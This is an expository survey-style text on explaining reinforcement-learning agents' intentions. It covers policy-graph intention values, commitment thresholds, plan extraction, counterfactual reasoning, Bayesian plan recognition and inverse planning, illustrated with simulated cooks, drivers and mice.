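A deadline gives a claim that people can easily check, such as "the cook will probably serve within thirty steps". However, the values then depend on how much time is left, so the observer needs a separate set for each number of remaining steps. A discount needs only one set of equations, but the resulting number is harder to explain. Either way, the observer has to choose a time scale. This also matters without an explicit deadline, because the cut-off and the length of the recordings then limit the values in less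 obvious ways.

The available software doesn't appear to offer either option. The documentation for HPAI-BSC's policy-graph library, *pgeon*, and its PyPI page, *pgeon-xai*, both cover building a graph from an agent's behaviour and running surrogate agents, but neither mentions intention values, deadlines or discounts. The code for Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' 2025 experiments is in a separate repository, and its instructions don't mention a deadline or discount either. The algorithm in the paper has only the cut-off. None of this documentation explains how the programs treat the last step of an episode, so anyone reusing them would need to check the code.

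### The commitment threshold

An intention value I_d(s) is a number between 0 and 1, but people usually want to know whether the agent intends to do something. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also worry that people will read too much into small probabilities. They therefore introduce a commitment threshold C, with 0 < C ≤ 1, and the observer attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) ≥ C.

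With C = 0.5, the cook in the first version of the example intends to serve in both A and B. With C = 0.8, it intends to serve only in B, and with C = 0.98, it doesn't intend to serve in either state. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more likely to be fulfilled but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. The method's measures of coverage and expected intention are meant to capture this trade-off.

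The commitment threshold represents how sceptical the person receiving the explanation is, and does not describe the agent, despite its name. The experiments on cooks and on driving both use 0.5, which HPAI-BSC calls reasonably high for reliability. In one of the group's examples, a cook has a value of 0.381 for putting an onion in a pot. Someone who accepts a threshold of 0.35 would say that the cook intends to do this, but someone who requires 0.5 would not.

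Values close to the threshold should be interpreted carefully. The cook in front of the finished soup has a value of 0.505, just enough to count as intending to serve. The probabilities in the graph are estimated from a limited number of visits, so a new set of recordings could easily put the value below 0.5. A different threshold could also change whether the cook counts as having the intention. An explanation that gives the value along with the intention would let people see how close it is to the threshold.

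An agent can have several intentions at once, because the values for different desires don't have to add up to 1. A cook that is about to put an onion in the pot may also be very likely to serve later. If there is no deadline, an agent that repeats a cycle of tasks could have high values for all of them in every state, and we could then learn little from the threshold about what it is doing now.

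### Wanting and being able

Montese (2026) raises a different objection, that the intention value combines how much the agent wants the outcome with how feasible the outcome is. The agent's choices, P(a|s), show how much it wants the outcome, while feasibility depends on how the environment responds, P(s'|s,a). A high value may come from a determined agent, an easy task or both. A low value may mean that the agent doesn't care, or that it is doing its best at something difficult.

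Her proposed solution, which she describes as ongoing work, is to calculate a second number. The potential intention is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. She defines it in words, but one can write it as an equation by replacing the agent's usual mix of actions with the best one:

PI(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s'|s,a) × PI(s')

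In S_d the potential intention is 1, because the agent can simply perform a_d. It is 0 in a dead end.

In the first version of the example, where the jam is permanent, the intention value at A is 0.783, whatever causes the jams. Suppose the cook always heads for the serving tile, but its partner gets in the way 20% of the time. The cook can't avoid this by acting differently, so the potential intention at A is 0.8. Its actual value is slightly lower only because it sometimes wanders off from B. Now suppose the cook could always reach B by walking straight ahead, but chooses to turn into the blocked corridor 20% of the time. The potential intention is then 1, and the gap between 0.783 and 1 is entirely due to the cook's own choices.

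This comparison could help explain changes in behaviour. Montese describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle suddenly cuts in, and the car brakes. If both the intention value and the potential intention for changing lanes drop, the manoeuvre has become harder. If only the intention value drops, the car could still change lanes but is choosing not to, perhaps because it prioritises safety.

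Potential intention also needs a deadline. If the jam clears after a step, the cook can keep trying until it gets through, so its potential intention is 1 even when its partner causes every jam. With a deadline of two actions, potential intention is again 0.8 if the partner causes the jams and 1 if the cook does.

The maximum is also sensitive to sparse data. If the agent has tried an action only once and it worked, the graph gives it a success probability of 1, and the calculation treats it as the best choice. If the agent never tried an action in a certain state, the graph has no record of what that action would do there, so the true potential may be higher than the calculated one.

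The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the same maximum more strictly. It assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and is built to act optimally. Such an agent intends to reach a set of states only if its policy makes the probability of reaching them as high as possible. Our cook would fail this test because it wanders away from the serving tile 10% of the time, and many real agents would fail too. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues stopped training their cooks early, and the cooks still behaved erratically at times. Montese's approach allows us to compare the two numbers and say that an agent is close to its best.

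But matching the maximum doesn't prove that the agent wants the outcome. If every action available at A led to B with the same probability, any cook would match the maximum there, including one that acted at random. To see whether the agent's choices matter, the observer would also need to calculate the lowest probability the agent could have produced. If that is nearly equal to the highest, the agent's behaviour in that state is no evidence of what it wants.

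### Intention as choice with commitment

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues base their idea of intention on Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 paper, *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. Following that paper, they say an agent intends to fulfil a desire if fulfilling it is possible and the agent commits to doing so. In a policy graph, P(s'|s,a) represents what is possible, and P(a|s) represents the agent's commitment.

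This is a considerable simplification. Theories in this tradition describe what the agent believes. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) explain in lecture slides that an agent that intends something believes it will succeed under normal circumstances. The probabilities in a policy graph come from the observer's counts, so they may differ from what the agent believes. For example, if a cook mistakes an ordinary counter for the serving tile and keeps trying to deliver soup there, most people would say that it intends to serve, but its intention value is 0. The value also doesn't distinguish an agent's aims from side effects that it expects but doesn't intend, such as pain at the dentist, the example used in the slides.

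Commitment also means something different. For Cohen and Levesque, a committed agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never will, or, in a weaker version, until the reason for the goal has gone. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this explicit by giving each intention a condition for how long it should remain in force, whereas an intention value has no such condition. Such an intention can lie dormant for a time while the agent still holds it.

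Two cooks with similar intention values can therefore differ greatly in commitment. Suppose one cook decides at the start whether to serve, with a probability of 0.5, and never changes its mind. Another always sets out to serve, but at each of seven steps has a 10% chance of giving up for good. Their intention values at the start are 0.5 and 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the first cook's opening move reveals a decision to serve, its value jumps to 1, while the other's rises only to 0.53 after one step without giving up. Tracking the values over time can reveal some of this difference. But if the predicates don't capture the first cook's decision, the graph will merge the games in which it means to serve with those in which it doesn't.

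Commitment also concerns what an agent would do if circumstances changed. HPAI-BSC gives the example of a chef who is making pasta when a friend phones to say they are bringing a takeaway. An intention value averages over whatever happened in the recordings, so if nobody ever phoned, it can't show whether the chef would carry on cooking. If there were enough calls, the observer could add a predicate for them and compare the chef's intention values with and without a call.

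## Plans and reasons read from the graph

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use intention values to explain what an agent intends to do, how it will do it and why it did what it just did. The answer to "what" is the list of desires whose intention values reach the commitment threshold. To answer "how" and "why", the observer also has to look at where the graph's arrows lead.

In Malle's terms, "what" and "why" questions are about the agent's reasons, and "how" questions are about enabling factors. The researchers leave out the causal history of reasons, assuming that whoever proposed a desire already knows why an agent might have it.

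### The optimistic plan

One algorithm answers "how" with a single plan:

1. If the agent could fulfil the desire in the current state, end the plan with the fulfilling action a_d.
2. Otherwise, look at every state that has ever followed this one and choose the one with the highest intention value.
3. Add that state, and the action that led to it, to the plan. Then repeat from there.

In the earlier example, where the cook may get jammed on its way from A to the serving tile at B, the plan from A is to walk to B and interact. To keep longer plans readable, the algorithm reports only the predicates that change at each step.

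This plan is called optimistic because it assumes that both the agent and the world behave in the best possible way. A step can be part of the plan even if it happened only once. Suppose a cook carrying soup walks around a counter 99 times out of 100, reaching a state with an intention value of 0.95. The other time, its partner leaves a direct path free and the cook goes straight to the serving tile, where it always serves. The direct path leads to a value of 1, so the algorithm presents it as the plan, although the cook almost never takes it.

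The observer can detect this by computing the probability of the plan:

P(plan) = P(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × P(a₁|s₁) × … × P(a_d|last state)

The direct path has a probability of 0.01, although the cook's intention value is about 0.95. The plan from A has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to the intention value of 0.783. A plan can have a low probability without being unusual, since ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.35. Comparing the plan with the most likely one helps show whether it is unusual. A standard shortest-path search can find the most likely plan if each arrow's length is the negative logarithm of its probability.

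Even a sensible plan may not predict what the agent will do. In one driving scene that Montese and colleagues describe, the car braked although the optimistic plan was to accelerate to the right.

The algorithm can also get stuck in a loop. If the jam at A clears after a step, every state in the example has an intention value of 1, so entering the jam looks as good as walking to B. A program that breaks ties in favour of the jam will go back and forth between A and the jam forever. A discount γ prevents this. The value of a state outside S_d is then γ times the average value of its successors, so the best successor always has a higher value than the current state, and the plan can't return to a state it has left. With γ = 0.9, B has a value of 0.975 and the jam only 0.754.

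### Plans that can fail

The other algorithm for "how" samples each action and next state from the probabilities in the graph. A run ends in success when it reaches a state in S_d, and in failure when the intention value falls below the commitment threshold. The observer repeats this many times and keeps both kinds of run.

About 80% of runs from A succeed and 20% end in the jam when the jam is permanent and the threshold is 0.5. Someone who asks how the cook will serve therefore also learns what is likely to stop it.

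The share of successful runs isn't the same as the intention value. A run succeeds as soon as the agent could fulfil the desire, even if it rarely does so in that state. For example, a run would count as successful once the cook faced the serving tile with soup, even if the cook served only one time in ten from there. Other runs are counted as failures too early. If a run stops at a state with an intention value of 0.45, the agent would still have fulfilled the desire 45% of the time. To estimate the intention value, the observer could continue each run until the agent performs a_d or can no longer do so.

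### Testing a reason

"Why do you do action a in state s?" has no answer if no desire reaches the threshold in s. The method then treats the action as unintentional, at least with respect to the desires the observer has proposed. Otherwise, it tests each attributed intention separately by computing the expected change in its value:

Δ(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × I_d(s') − I_d(s), summing over next states s'

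If Δ is positive, the action furthers the desire, which counts as a reason for the action. If not, the action may still be a gamble. In the 2024 version of the paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of people who buy a lottery ticket to get rich, although it will probably leave them slightly poorer. The method therefore also reports the probability that the value will rise and its expected level if it does.

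The published formula for the gamble test counts an unchanged value as a rise, so an action that does nothing, such as interacting with an onion dispenser when the agent's hands are full, has a 100% chance of a "rise" of zero.

The formula for Δ also has no special rule for the action that fulfils the desire. Once the cook has served, its hands are empty and its intention value for serving again may be low, so serving could appear to work against the desire to serve. The observer should therefore count fulfilment as a value of 1, which gives serving a Δ of 0.022 at B, where the intention value is 0.978.

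### Why a consistent agent seems to have no reasons

The test for Δ has a more serious problem. It follows from the equation for states outside S_d, once we group the average over next states by action:

I_d(s) = Σ P(a|s) × [Σ P(s'|s,a) × I_d(s')]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire after taking action a. Subtracting I_d(s) from both sides gives

Σ P(a|s) × Δ(s,a) = 0

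The average of the expected changes, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is therefore zero. If the agent always takes the same action in s, that action has a Δ of zero, however useful the action is.

Suppose the cook at A always walks towards the serving tile, and its partner causes the jams. Walking has a 0.8 chance of raising the value from 0.783 to 0.978, a rise of 0.196, and a 0.2 chance of reducing it to 0. The expected change is 0.8 × 0.196 − 0.2 × 0.783 = 0. The method would classify walking to the serving tile as a gamble, although it is the obvious action for a cook holding a bowl of soup.

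In one graph from the 2024 paper, the cook in State 84 has an intention value of 0.82 for serving. The method explains why the cook would interact there by giving a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in that value. We should expect a change this close to zero if the cook nearly always interacts there.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, call this quantity the advantage function. The advantage of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the total expected from the agent's usual mix of actions. If the only reward is 1 for fulfilling the desire, the advantage equals Δ. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) interprets the advantage as the causal effect of the action on the expected reward. In *Skill or Luck?* (2024), Pan and Schölkopf add a matching term for the environment. They use both terms to split a trajectory's outcome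 into the effect of the agent's choices, which they call skill, and the effect of chance events, which they call luck.

The table applies this to the cook, assuming that it always walks on from A and that serving always works.

| What happens | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| At A, the cook walks on and reaches B | 0 | +0.196 |
| At A, the cook walks on and gets jammed | 0 | −0.783 |
| At B, the cook serves | +0.022 | 0 |
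| At B, the cook wanders back to A | −0.196 | 0 |

For a cook that reaches B and serves, the starting value of 0.783 plus 0.196 and 0.022 equals 1, apart from rounding. If the cook caused the jams by sometimes turning into a blocked corridor, the skill and luck figures in the top two rows would swap. Walking straight on would then have a Δ of 0.196 and count as a reason.

Δ compares an action with the agent's own habits. It is good for finding choices that are better or worse than usual, but someone who asks why a cook walks to the serving tile probably isn't asking for that comparison.

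The cut-off used to compute intention values can also make Δ positive when it should be zero. In the earlier example of a cook waiting with soup among ten similar states, the algorithm gave each state an intention value of 0.271 instead of 1. The average value over the next states is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.271 = 0.344. If the cook always takes the same action there, the computed Δ for that action is 0.344 − 0.271 = 0.073, even though the action does not change the true intention value.

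### State 11

The 2025 paper works through all three questions for State 11, in which a cook with a dish faces finished soup and has an intention value of 0.505 for serving. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues had trained this cook to work with an agent that imitates human players. This partner is to the southwest in State 11, where the cook only ever interacted, moved up or moved down.

With a threshold of 0.5, the answer to "what" is that the cook intends to serve. The cook interacts because doing so raises the intention value by 0.08. The plan is to interact, go right, go down and interact again, and the value rises to 0.82, then 0.89, then 1.

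The researchers then looked in the graph to find out why the starting value was so low. In State 11, the partner is close to the dishes and often takes one. It then can't pick up the soup and is stuck holding the dish, so it stops cooking. The researchers say this is why the cook often lets its partner serve.

This explanation seems incomplete. If the cook mainly failed to serve because it gave way in State 11, interacting should raise its probability of serving close to 1, but the probability rises only to 0.505 + 0.08 = 0.585. In the graph, the cook still has a 41.5% chance of not serving even when it tries to take the soup. Some of this could come from the partner reaching the soup first, from something going wrong later, or from the cut-off, which may also account for part of the 0.08.

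The plan also shows how optimistic the first algorithm is. The average value after interacting is 0.585, but the plan continues from a state with a value of 0.82. If both figures are right, interacting can lead to that state at most 71% of the time (0.585/0.82 = 0.71). In the plan, an onion also appears in the empty pot as the cook steps down towards the serving tile. The cook is carrying soup, so its partner must have put the onion there, and the delivery doesn't depend on it.

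The published plan for State 11 may also contain a mistake. The 2024 version gives the same plan, with the same three values, for State 84 in a graph that leaves out the partner. Adding the partner's position would normally change at least some of the values, so the plan for State 11 may come from that older graph.

### Why not the other action?

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took road A usually wants to know why it didn't take another route. One way to answer is to work out what would have happened on the other route. If that trip would have taken longer, the car took road A to save time.

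With a policy graph, the observer can ask "why" about each of the two actions and compare the answers. This avoids the problem with consistent agents, because subtracting one Δ from the other cancels the starting value and leaves the difference between the probabilities of fulfilling the desire after each action. At B, that probability is 1 after serving and 0.783 after wandering back. The explanation "Serving now is certain to work, while walking away leaves a 78% chance" is also easier to understand than a Δ of 0.022.

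Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, proposed explaining a simulated robot's actions by their chance of success, for example that one action gives an 85% chance and another only 38%. Their simplest method counts how often the robot took an action in a given state and calculates the share of those cases in which it went on to reach the goal. The counts cover the whole learning process, so they include attempts from before the robot had learned to do the task well. A policy graph built from a trained agent's behaviour leaves out those early attempts.

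For State 11, we can use the same comparison to infer something the paper doesn't report. Interacting raises the intention value, so moving up or down must lower it on average. If the cook interacts half the time, the value would average 0.425 after the other two actions, compared with 0.585 after interacting.

Two actions can also have the same value but lead to different states. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares the future states an agent expects after its best and second-best actions. For a simulated taxi, the comparison showed two equally good routes. An observer with a policy graph could make a similar comparison by following the arrows after each action to see which states the agent tends to visit.

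None of this works for an action the agent never took in a given state. The graph can't explain why the cook in State 11 didn't go left, because the recordings contain no case of it going left there. The estimate of P(s'|s, left) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, not zero. This happens more often the more consistent the agent is. If the agent always takes the same action in a state, Δ is zero there and the graph has no alternative to compare that action with.

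### What interventions would add

An observer with access to the game could fill such gaps by making a cook go left in State 11 many times. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest building a policy that seeks out rarely seen states and actions. The result would be an interventional model, P(s'|do(a), s), where do(a) means that someone imposed the action instead of letting the agent choose. To find out whether the cook would still have served, the observer would then have to return control to the cook, which may now be in a state it never reached by itself.

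Interventions can also correct probabilities for actions the agent did take. Suppose the partner is close to the soup half the time, but the predicates leave this out. When the partner is far away, the cook interacts with probability 0.9, and interacting always gets the soup. When the partner is close, the cook interacts with probability 0.1, and interacting gets the soup half the time. In the recordings, interacting works in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of cases. If someone made the cook interact every time, it would work in only 75%. The recorded figure is higher because the cook interacts mostly when its partner is far away, where interacting always works.

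Even a perfect interventional model can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose there are two routes to the serving tile, and each is free half the time. The cook went right and its partner blocked it. If the partner always blocks exactly one route, going left would have worked. If the partner always blocks both or neither, going left would have failed. The probabilities in the graph are the same in both cases, and so are the results of any experiment that tries one route at a time.

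In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities allowed by any causal model consistent with the graph, instead of picking one model. In a small example with three states, one of these ranges runs from 0 to 1. They narrow the ranges with two assumptions. The first is that the outcome would have been different only if the alternative action made a different outcome relatively more likely. The second is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under the alternative action, and can't make an outcome that was possible but didn't occur more likely.

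In the small example, these assumptions reduce the range from 0–1 to a single value, 0.6. But they can be wrong. The two routes in the kitchen have the same odds, so the first assumption implies that the left route would certainly have been blocked too. If the partner always blocks exactly one route, the left route would certainly have been open.

Another source of uncertainty is the limited number of observations used to estimate the graph's probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) account for this in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* by giving each probability a range as well. They then search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a better outcome under every model within those ranges.

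An observer who knows how the environment works can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down a causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) does this for a strategy game. To explain why an agent built a supply depot and not something else, the method compares the chains of effects that lead from each action to the reward. The resulting explanation is that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. However, Cruz and colleagues point out that this method requires knowing the causal model in advance, which they consider impossible for large problems.

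## Inferring hidden goals with Bayes' rule

An observer can use a policy graph to estimate how likely a cook is to serve soup, but the graph has no node for what the cook wants. Bayesian models add a hidden node for it, like G in the first kitchen example. The observer gives each possible goal a prior probability and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

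P(actions) is the same for every goal and only makes the probabilities of the goals add up to 1. P(actions | goal) is the difficult term, because the observer has to know how the agent would behave under goals it may never have had. Early researchers wrote this knowledge down by hand as a library of plans, and later ones derived it from the assumption that agents act more or less rationally.

### Plan recognition in stories

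Plan recognition means inferring the plan behind a series of actions. In 1986, Kautz and Allen proposed looking for the smallest set of plans that accounts for every action. Their method doesn't consider how common each plan is. For example, a cook who picks up an onion may be filling the pot or tidying the counter. Each explanation needs only one plan, so the method can't choose between them, even if cooks hardly ever tidy.

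Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman used probabilities to solve this problem. Their 1991 paper, *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, describes a system that uses general facts about the world to build a Bayesian network for the actions it observes, then looks for the most probable plans. They developed the approach further in a 1993 article, *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition*.

Their main application was understanding stories. The network grows as the program reads. In an example from *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990, online 2013), the program reads that Jack went to the liquor store and adds nodes for a plan to buy liquor, because that explanation is probable enough to consider. Leaving out improbable explanations keeps the network small.

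Stories also differ from life in what they leave out. If we read that Jack wanted lunch and that there was an onion in the cupboard, we would expect the onion to end up in his lunch. If we noticed an onion in a friend's cupboard, we would conclude much less, because the friend probably has plenty of other food. Charniak and Goldman (1989, online 2013), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, attribute the difference to the storyteller's choice of what to mention. If objects that play a part in a plan are k times as likely to be mentioned as other objects, a mention makes it k times as likely that the object plays a part.

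The same reasoning applies to records of AI agents. A complete log is like life, whereas a developer's selection of clips showing what an agent can do is more like a story. An observer who treats them alike will misjudge how much each detail reveals.

### Actions that never come

Not seeing an action can also be evidence. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999, online 2013) gives the example of a space station operator who opens a panel and starts a generator. These two steps complete a plan to increase the power supply, but they also begin a plan to raise the oxygen level, which ends with switching on an oxygen generator. If the operator goes on to do other things without switching on the oxygen generator, the oxygen plan becomes less likely.

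According to Goldman and his co-authors, Charniak and Goldman's networks couldn't reason in this way because they had no means of representing that an action hadn't happened yet. The newer model describes how an agent carries out its plans:

1. The agent chooses its goals and a method for achieving each one. This determines which actions are pending, meaning that the agent could do them next.
2. The agent picks one of the pending actions and does it.
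3. That action leaves the pending set, and any actions that had to wait for it join the set. The agent then picks again.

Suppose the agent has two pending actions, switching on the oxygen generator and checking the temperature, and is equally likely to pick either. Half the time, it will check the temperature first. If only the temperature check is pending, the agent is certain to do it. Seeing the check therefore halves the odds that switching on the generator was also pending.

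In the full example, the two plans start with a probability of 0.64 each. These can add up to more than 1 because the operator may be pursuing both plans. After the operator checks the temperature, the probability of the power plan rises to 0.74 and that of the oxygen plan falls to 0.48. After the operator also turns up the thermostat, they are 0.83 and 0.31. This reasoning assumes that the observer would have noticed the missing action if it had happened. If a camera saves only every fifth step, an action's absence from the record is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

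The model can also use context. In one example, the operator wants more power exactly when the crew is preparing for a spacewalk. An observer who learns of the preparations raises the probability of that goal from 0.5 to 1 before seeing any action.

An assistant that helps an agent needs to track which of them took each action. Suppose two plans begin with the same action, but only one continues with action b. If the agent does b, the observer can be sure the agent is following that plan. But if the assistant does b on the agent's behalf, Goldman and colleagues leave the plan's probability at 0.67, because the assistant's action is not evidence of what the agent wants.

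### Context that changes along the way

In the space station model, context affects only the initial choice of goals, and the agent's actions don't change the world. But a driver's plans depend on constantly changing traffic. In *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, Pynadath and Wellman (2000, online 2013) model driving with a grammar. Just as a sentence breaks down into phrases and words, a plan to pass another car breaks down into moving left and then right, or right and then left. The probability of each option depends on the current state, which includes the cars' positions and speeds and things the observer can't see, such as the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. For example, drivers are more likely to pass if they are aggressive, and less likely to when they are close to their intended exit.

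The observer doesn't need to see the driver's actions either. If the car is further left than it was a moment ago, the model infers which actions could have moved it there and which plans could have led to those actions. It also updates its estimates of the driver's hidden characteristics.

Tracking every combination of plans and states would have required a table with more than 10²⁵ entries. Pynadath and Wellman avoided this by storing separate probabilities for each level of the plan, and their program updated its estimates in about a second. The amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of possible hidden states, so the method can handle only a few hidden characteristics. It also requires the steps of a plan to have a fixed order.

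All of these models need someone to supply the probabilities. Charniak and Goldman say they wanted to collect statistics for theirs but had no idea how. An observer who has the agent's program can get the probabilities from it, but an observer of an opaque agent can't. Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall (2020), in *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games*, took them from a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Their model predicted the program's next action correctly about 89% of the time.

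### Inverse planning

If we assume that an agent chooses sensible ways to reach its goals, we can calculate how it would behave under each goal, even in a situation nobody has seen before. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) call this approach inverse planning, because the observer uses a model of how agents plan to work backwards from the agent's actions to its goal.

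Real agents aren't perfectly consistent, so the model lets them choose worse actions some of the time. The usual way to do this is with the Boltzmann formula:

P(a|s,g) = exp(β × Q_g(s,a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_g(s,b)), summing over all available actions b

Q_g(s,a) measures how good action a is for an agent with goal g in state s. In the simplest case, it is minus the number of steps the agent still needs to reach the goal. β measures how consistently the agent picks better actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

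Suppose an empty-handed cook stands between the dishes on its left and the onions on its right, and can go only left or right. It wants either to serve soup or to fill the pot, and we consider both equally likely. Going left saves two steps if it wants to serve, and going right saves two steps if it wants to fill the pot. With β = 0.973, the formula gives a probability of 0.875 that it goes left if it wants to serve and 0.125 if it wants to fill the pot, so going left is seven times as likely if it wants to serve.

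The cook goes left. It then steps up, towards the dishes but also towards a longer route back to the onions. Let the probability of this step be 0.8 if it wants to serve and 0.4 if it wants to fill the pot, a ratio of 2. To update the odds, we multiply them by each ratio in turn:

| What we have seen | Likelihood ratio | Odds of serving | P(serve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| The cook goes left | 7 | 7 to 1 | 0.875 |
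| The cook steps up | 2 | 14 to 1 | 0.933 |

These results depend on β. With β = 0.1, we would expect the cook to go the wrong way almost as often as the right way. Going left would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.22 and raise the probability of serving from 0.5 to 0.55.

### Do people reason this way?

Baker and his co-authors wanted to know whether inverse planning matches human judgement, which is a different question from whether it finds an agent's real goal.

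In their experiments, volunteers watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked destinations and rated how likely it was to be heading for each. The first two experiments had 16 participants each.

In some of the mazes, a wall had a gap. If the dot went around the wall when the gap offered a shorter way to destination B, participants concluded that it was probably heading for A. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

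Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of several models. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings. It could explain the detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β of 0.5. A model in which the goal can change reached 0.97, with a β of 2 and a 25% chance of a change after each move. A simple rule based only on the latest move did almost as well, at 0.96. The changing-goal model did better mainly in cases where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path made the goal clear.

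A close match with human judgement suggests that people will find a model's conclusions natural, which helps with interpretability. The match isn't evidence that the model is reliable, because people may misjudge an agent in ways that match the model's errors.

### When part of the world is hidden

An observer may not know what the agent can see. Suppose a cook walks past a finished soup. A cook that wants to fill the pots does this with probability 0.8. A cook that wants to serve walks past with probability 0.1 if it sees the soup and 0.8 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes the cook saw the soup and considers the two goals equally likely will put the probability that it wants to serve at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11.

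If there is only a 50% chance that the cook could see the soup, the observer should sum over both possibilities:

P(walks past | serve) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

The probability that the cook wants to serve is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.8) = 0.36. The same calculation raises the probability that the cook didn't see the soup from 0.5 to 0.64.

Summing also works when none of the agent's actions are observed. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer an agent's goal from a single snapshot. They sum over the paths the agent could have taken through the observed state, weighting each path by its probability under the Boltzmann formula, divided by its length. They divide by length because a snapshot taken at a random moment is less likely to catch any particular point on a long path.

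There can be infinitely many such paths, so the program must sample them. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed state. It needed more than 300,000 samples per goal in a small grid. Chandra and colleagues instead work backwards from the observed state, as graphics software traces rays of light back from the camera, and need about ten samples. Their results correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 participants.

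This approach could help with the camera that saves only every fifth step. We can use a model of how the agent plans to infer which missing actions were likely, which we can't do by counting alone. These inferences are less reliable if the model is inaccurate.

### Which action supports which goal

An observer who says that a cook probably wants to serve should be able to point to the evidence. Weight of evidence measures how strongly an action supports one goal over another:

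weight = log₂ [P(a | s, first goal) / P(a | s, second goal)]

A positive weight favours the first goal and a negative weight favours the second. In the example, going left has a weight of log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits in favour of serving, and stepping up has a weight of 1 bit. The weights add up to 3.81 bits, which gives the final odds of 14 to 1. An explanation with room for only one action should mention that the cook went left.

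*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* builds explanations on this measure and reports how participants responded. The measure suits questions such as "Why do you think it wants to serve and not to fill the pot?" because its calculation includes both goals.

Weight of evidence also avoids a problem with policy graphs, which compare an action with the agent's own habits, so an action that the agent always takes has an expected change of zero. This method instead compares the action with what the agent would do under another goal, so even a completely predictable action can have a large weight of evidence.

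However, the weight explains why the observer believes something, which may not be why the agent acted. An agent may have to wait for soup to cook before serving it, but waiting has a weight of zero if an agent with the other goal would be just as likely to wait.

### Goals that change

An agent may pursue several goals in turn, and treating them as one can give a misleading result. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduced PRISM, a method that allows the intention to change at any step. PRISM is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which uses behaviour to infer a reward function, a score for each action in each state. It learns a separate reward function for each intention, so researchers have to specify how many intentions there are but not what they are.

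A small neural network reads the trajectory and gives each intention k a weight f_k at every step. PRISM then combines these weights with the Boltzmann formula:

P(intention k at this step) = f_k × P_k(a|s) / Σ f_j × P_j(a|s), summing over all intentions j

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the network's weights in place of the prior. If two intentions have equal weights and the action is seven times as likely under the first, the first gets a probability of 0.875. The program alternates between estimating the intentions at each step and improving the reward functions and the network, until the results settle.

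The researchers tested PRISM on three sets of data:

- **A simulated grid.** The agent heads for one corner, but is more likely to give up and go to the opposite corner the more often it runs into barriers. In 1,024 trajectories, PRISM tracked this growing frustration and predicted behaviour better than four other methods.
- **Mice in a maze.** Ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. With three intentions, PRISM found patterns that the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on new data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method. (Higher is better.)
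- **Robot arms under human control.** From videos and recorded movements, PRISM found four phases, which the researchers named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling.

PRISM recovered the second goal in the grid most accurately, but not the first. Its error on the first goal was 2.40, compared with 2.06 for a method that assumes a single goal. The researchers nevertheless write that PRISM was the most accurate on both goals.

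The likelihood scores may also be too high. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. If the test scores use the resulting weights, the network can give more weight to whichever intention fits the action it was given, and the scores overstate how well PRISM predicts. Sheng and colleagues don't explain how they avoid this.

The number of intentions is also partly a matter of judgement. For the robot arms, the score kept improving up to six intentions, the most tested. The analysis used four because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. That is a sensible way to get a readable explanation, but it doesn't establish that the people controlling the arms had four intentions.

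### Having a goal and reaching it

P(goal | actions) is the probability that the agent has a goal, given what it has done, whereas the intention value is the probability that it will fulfil a desire, given where it is now.

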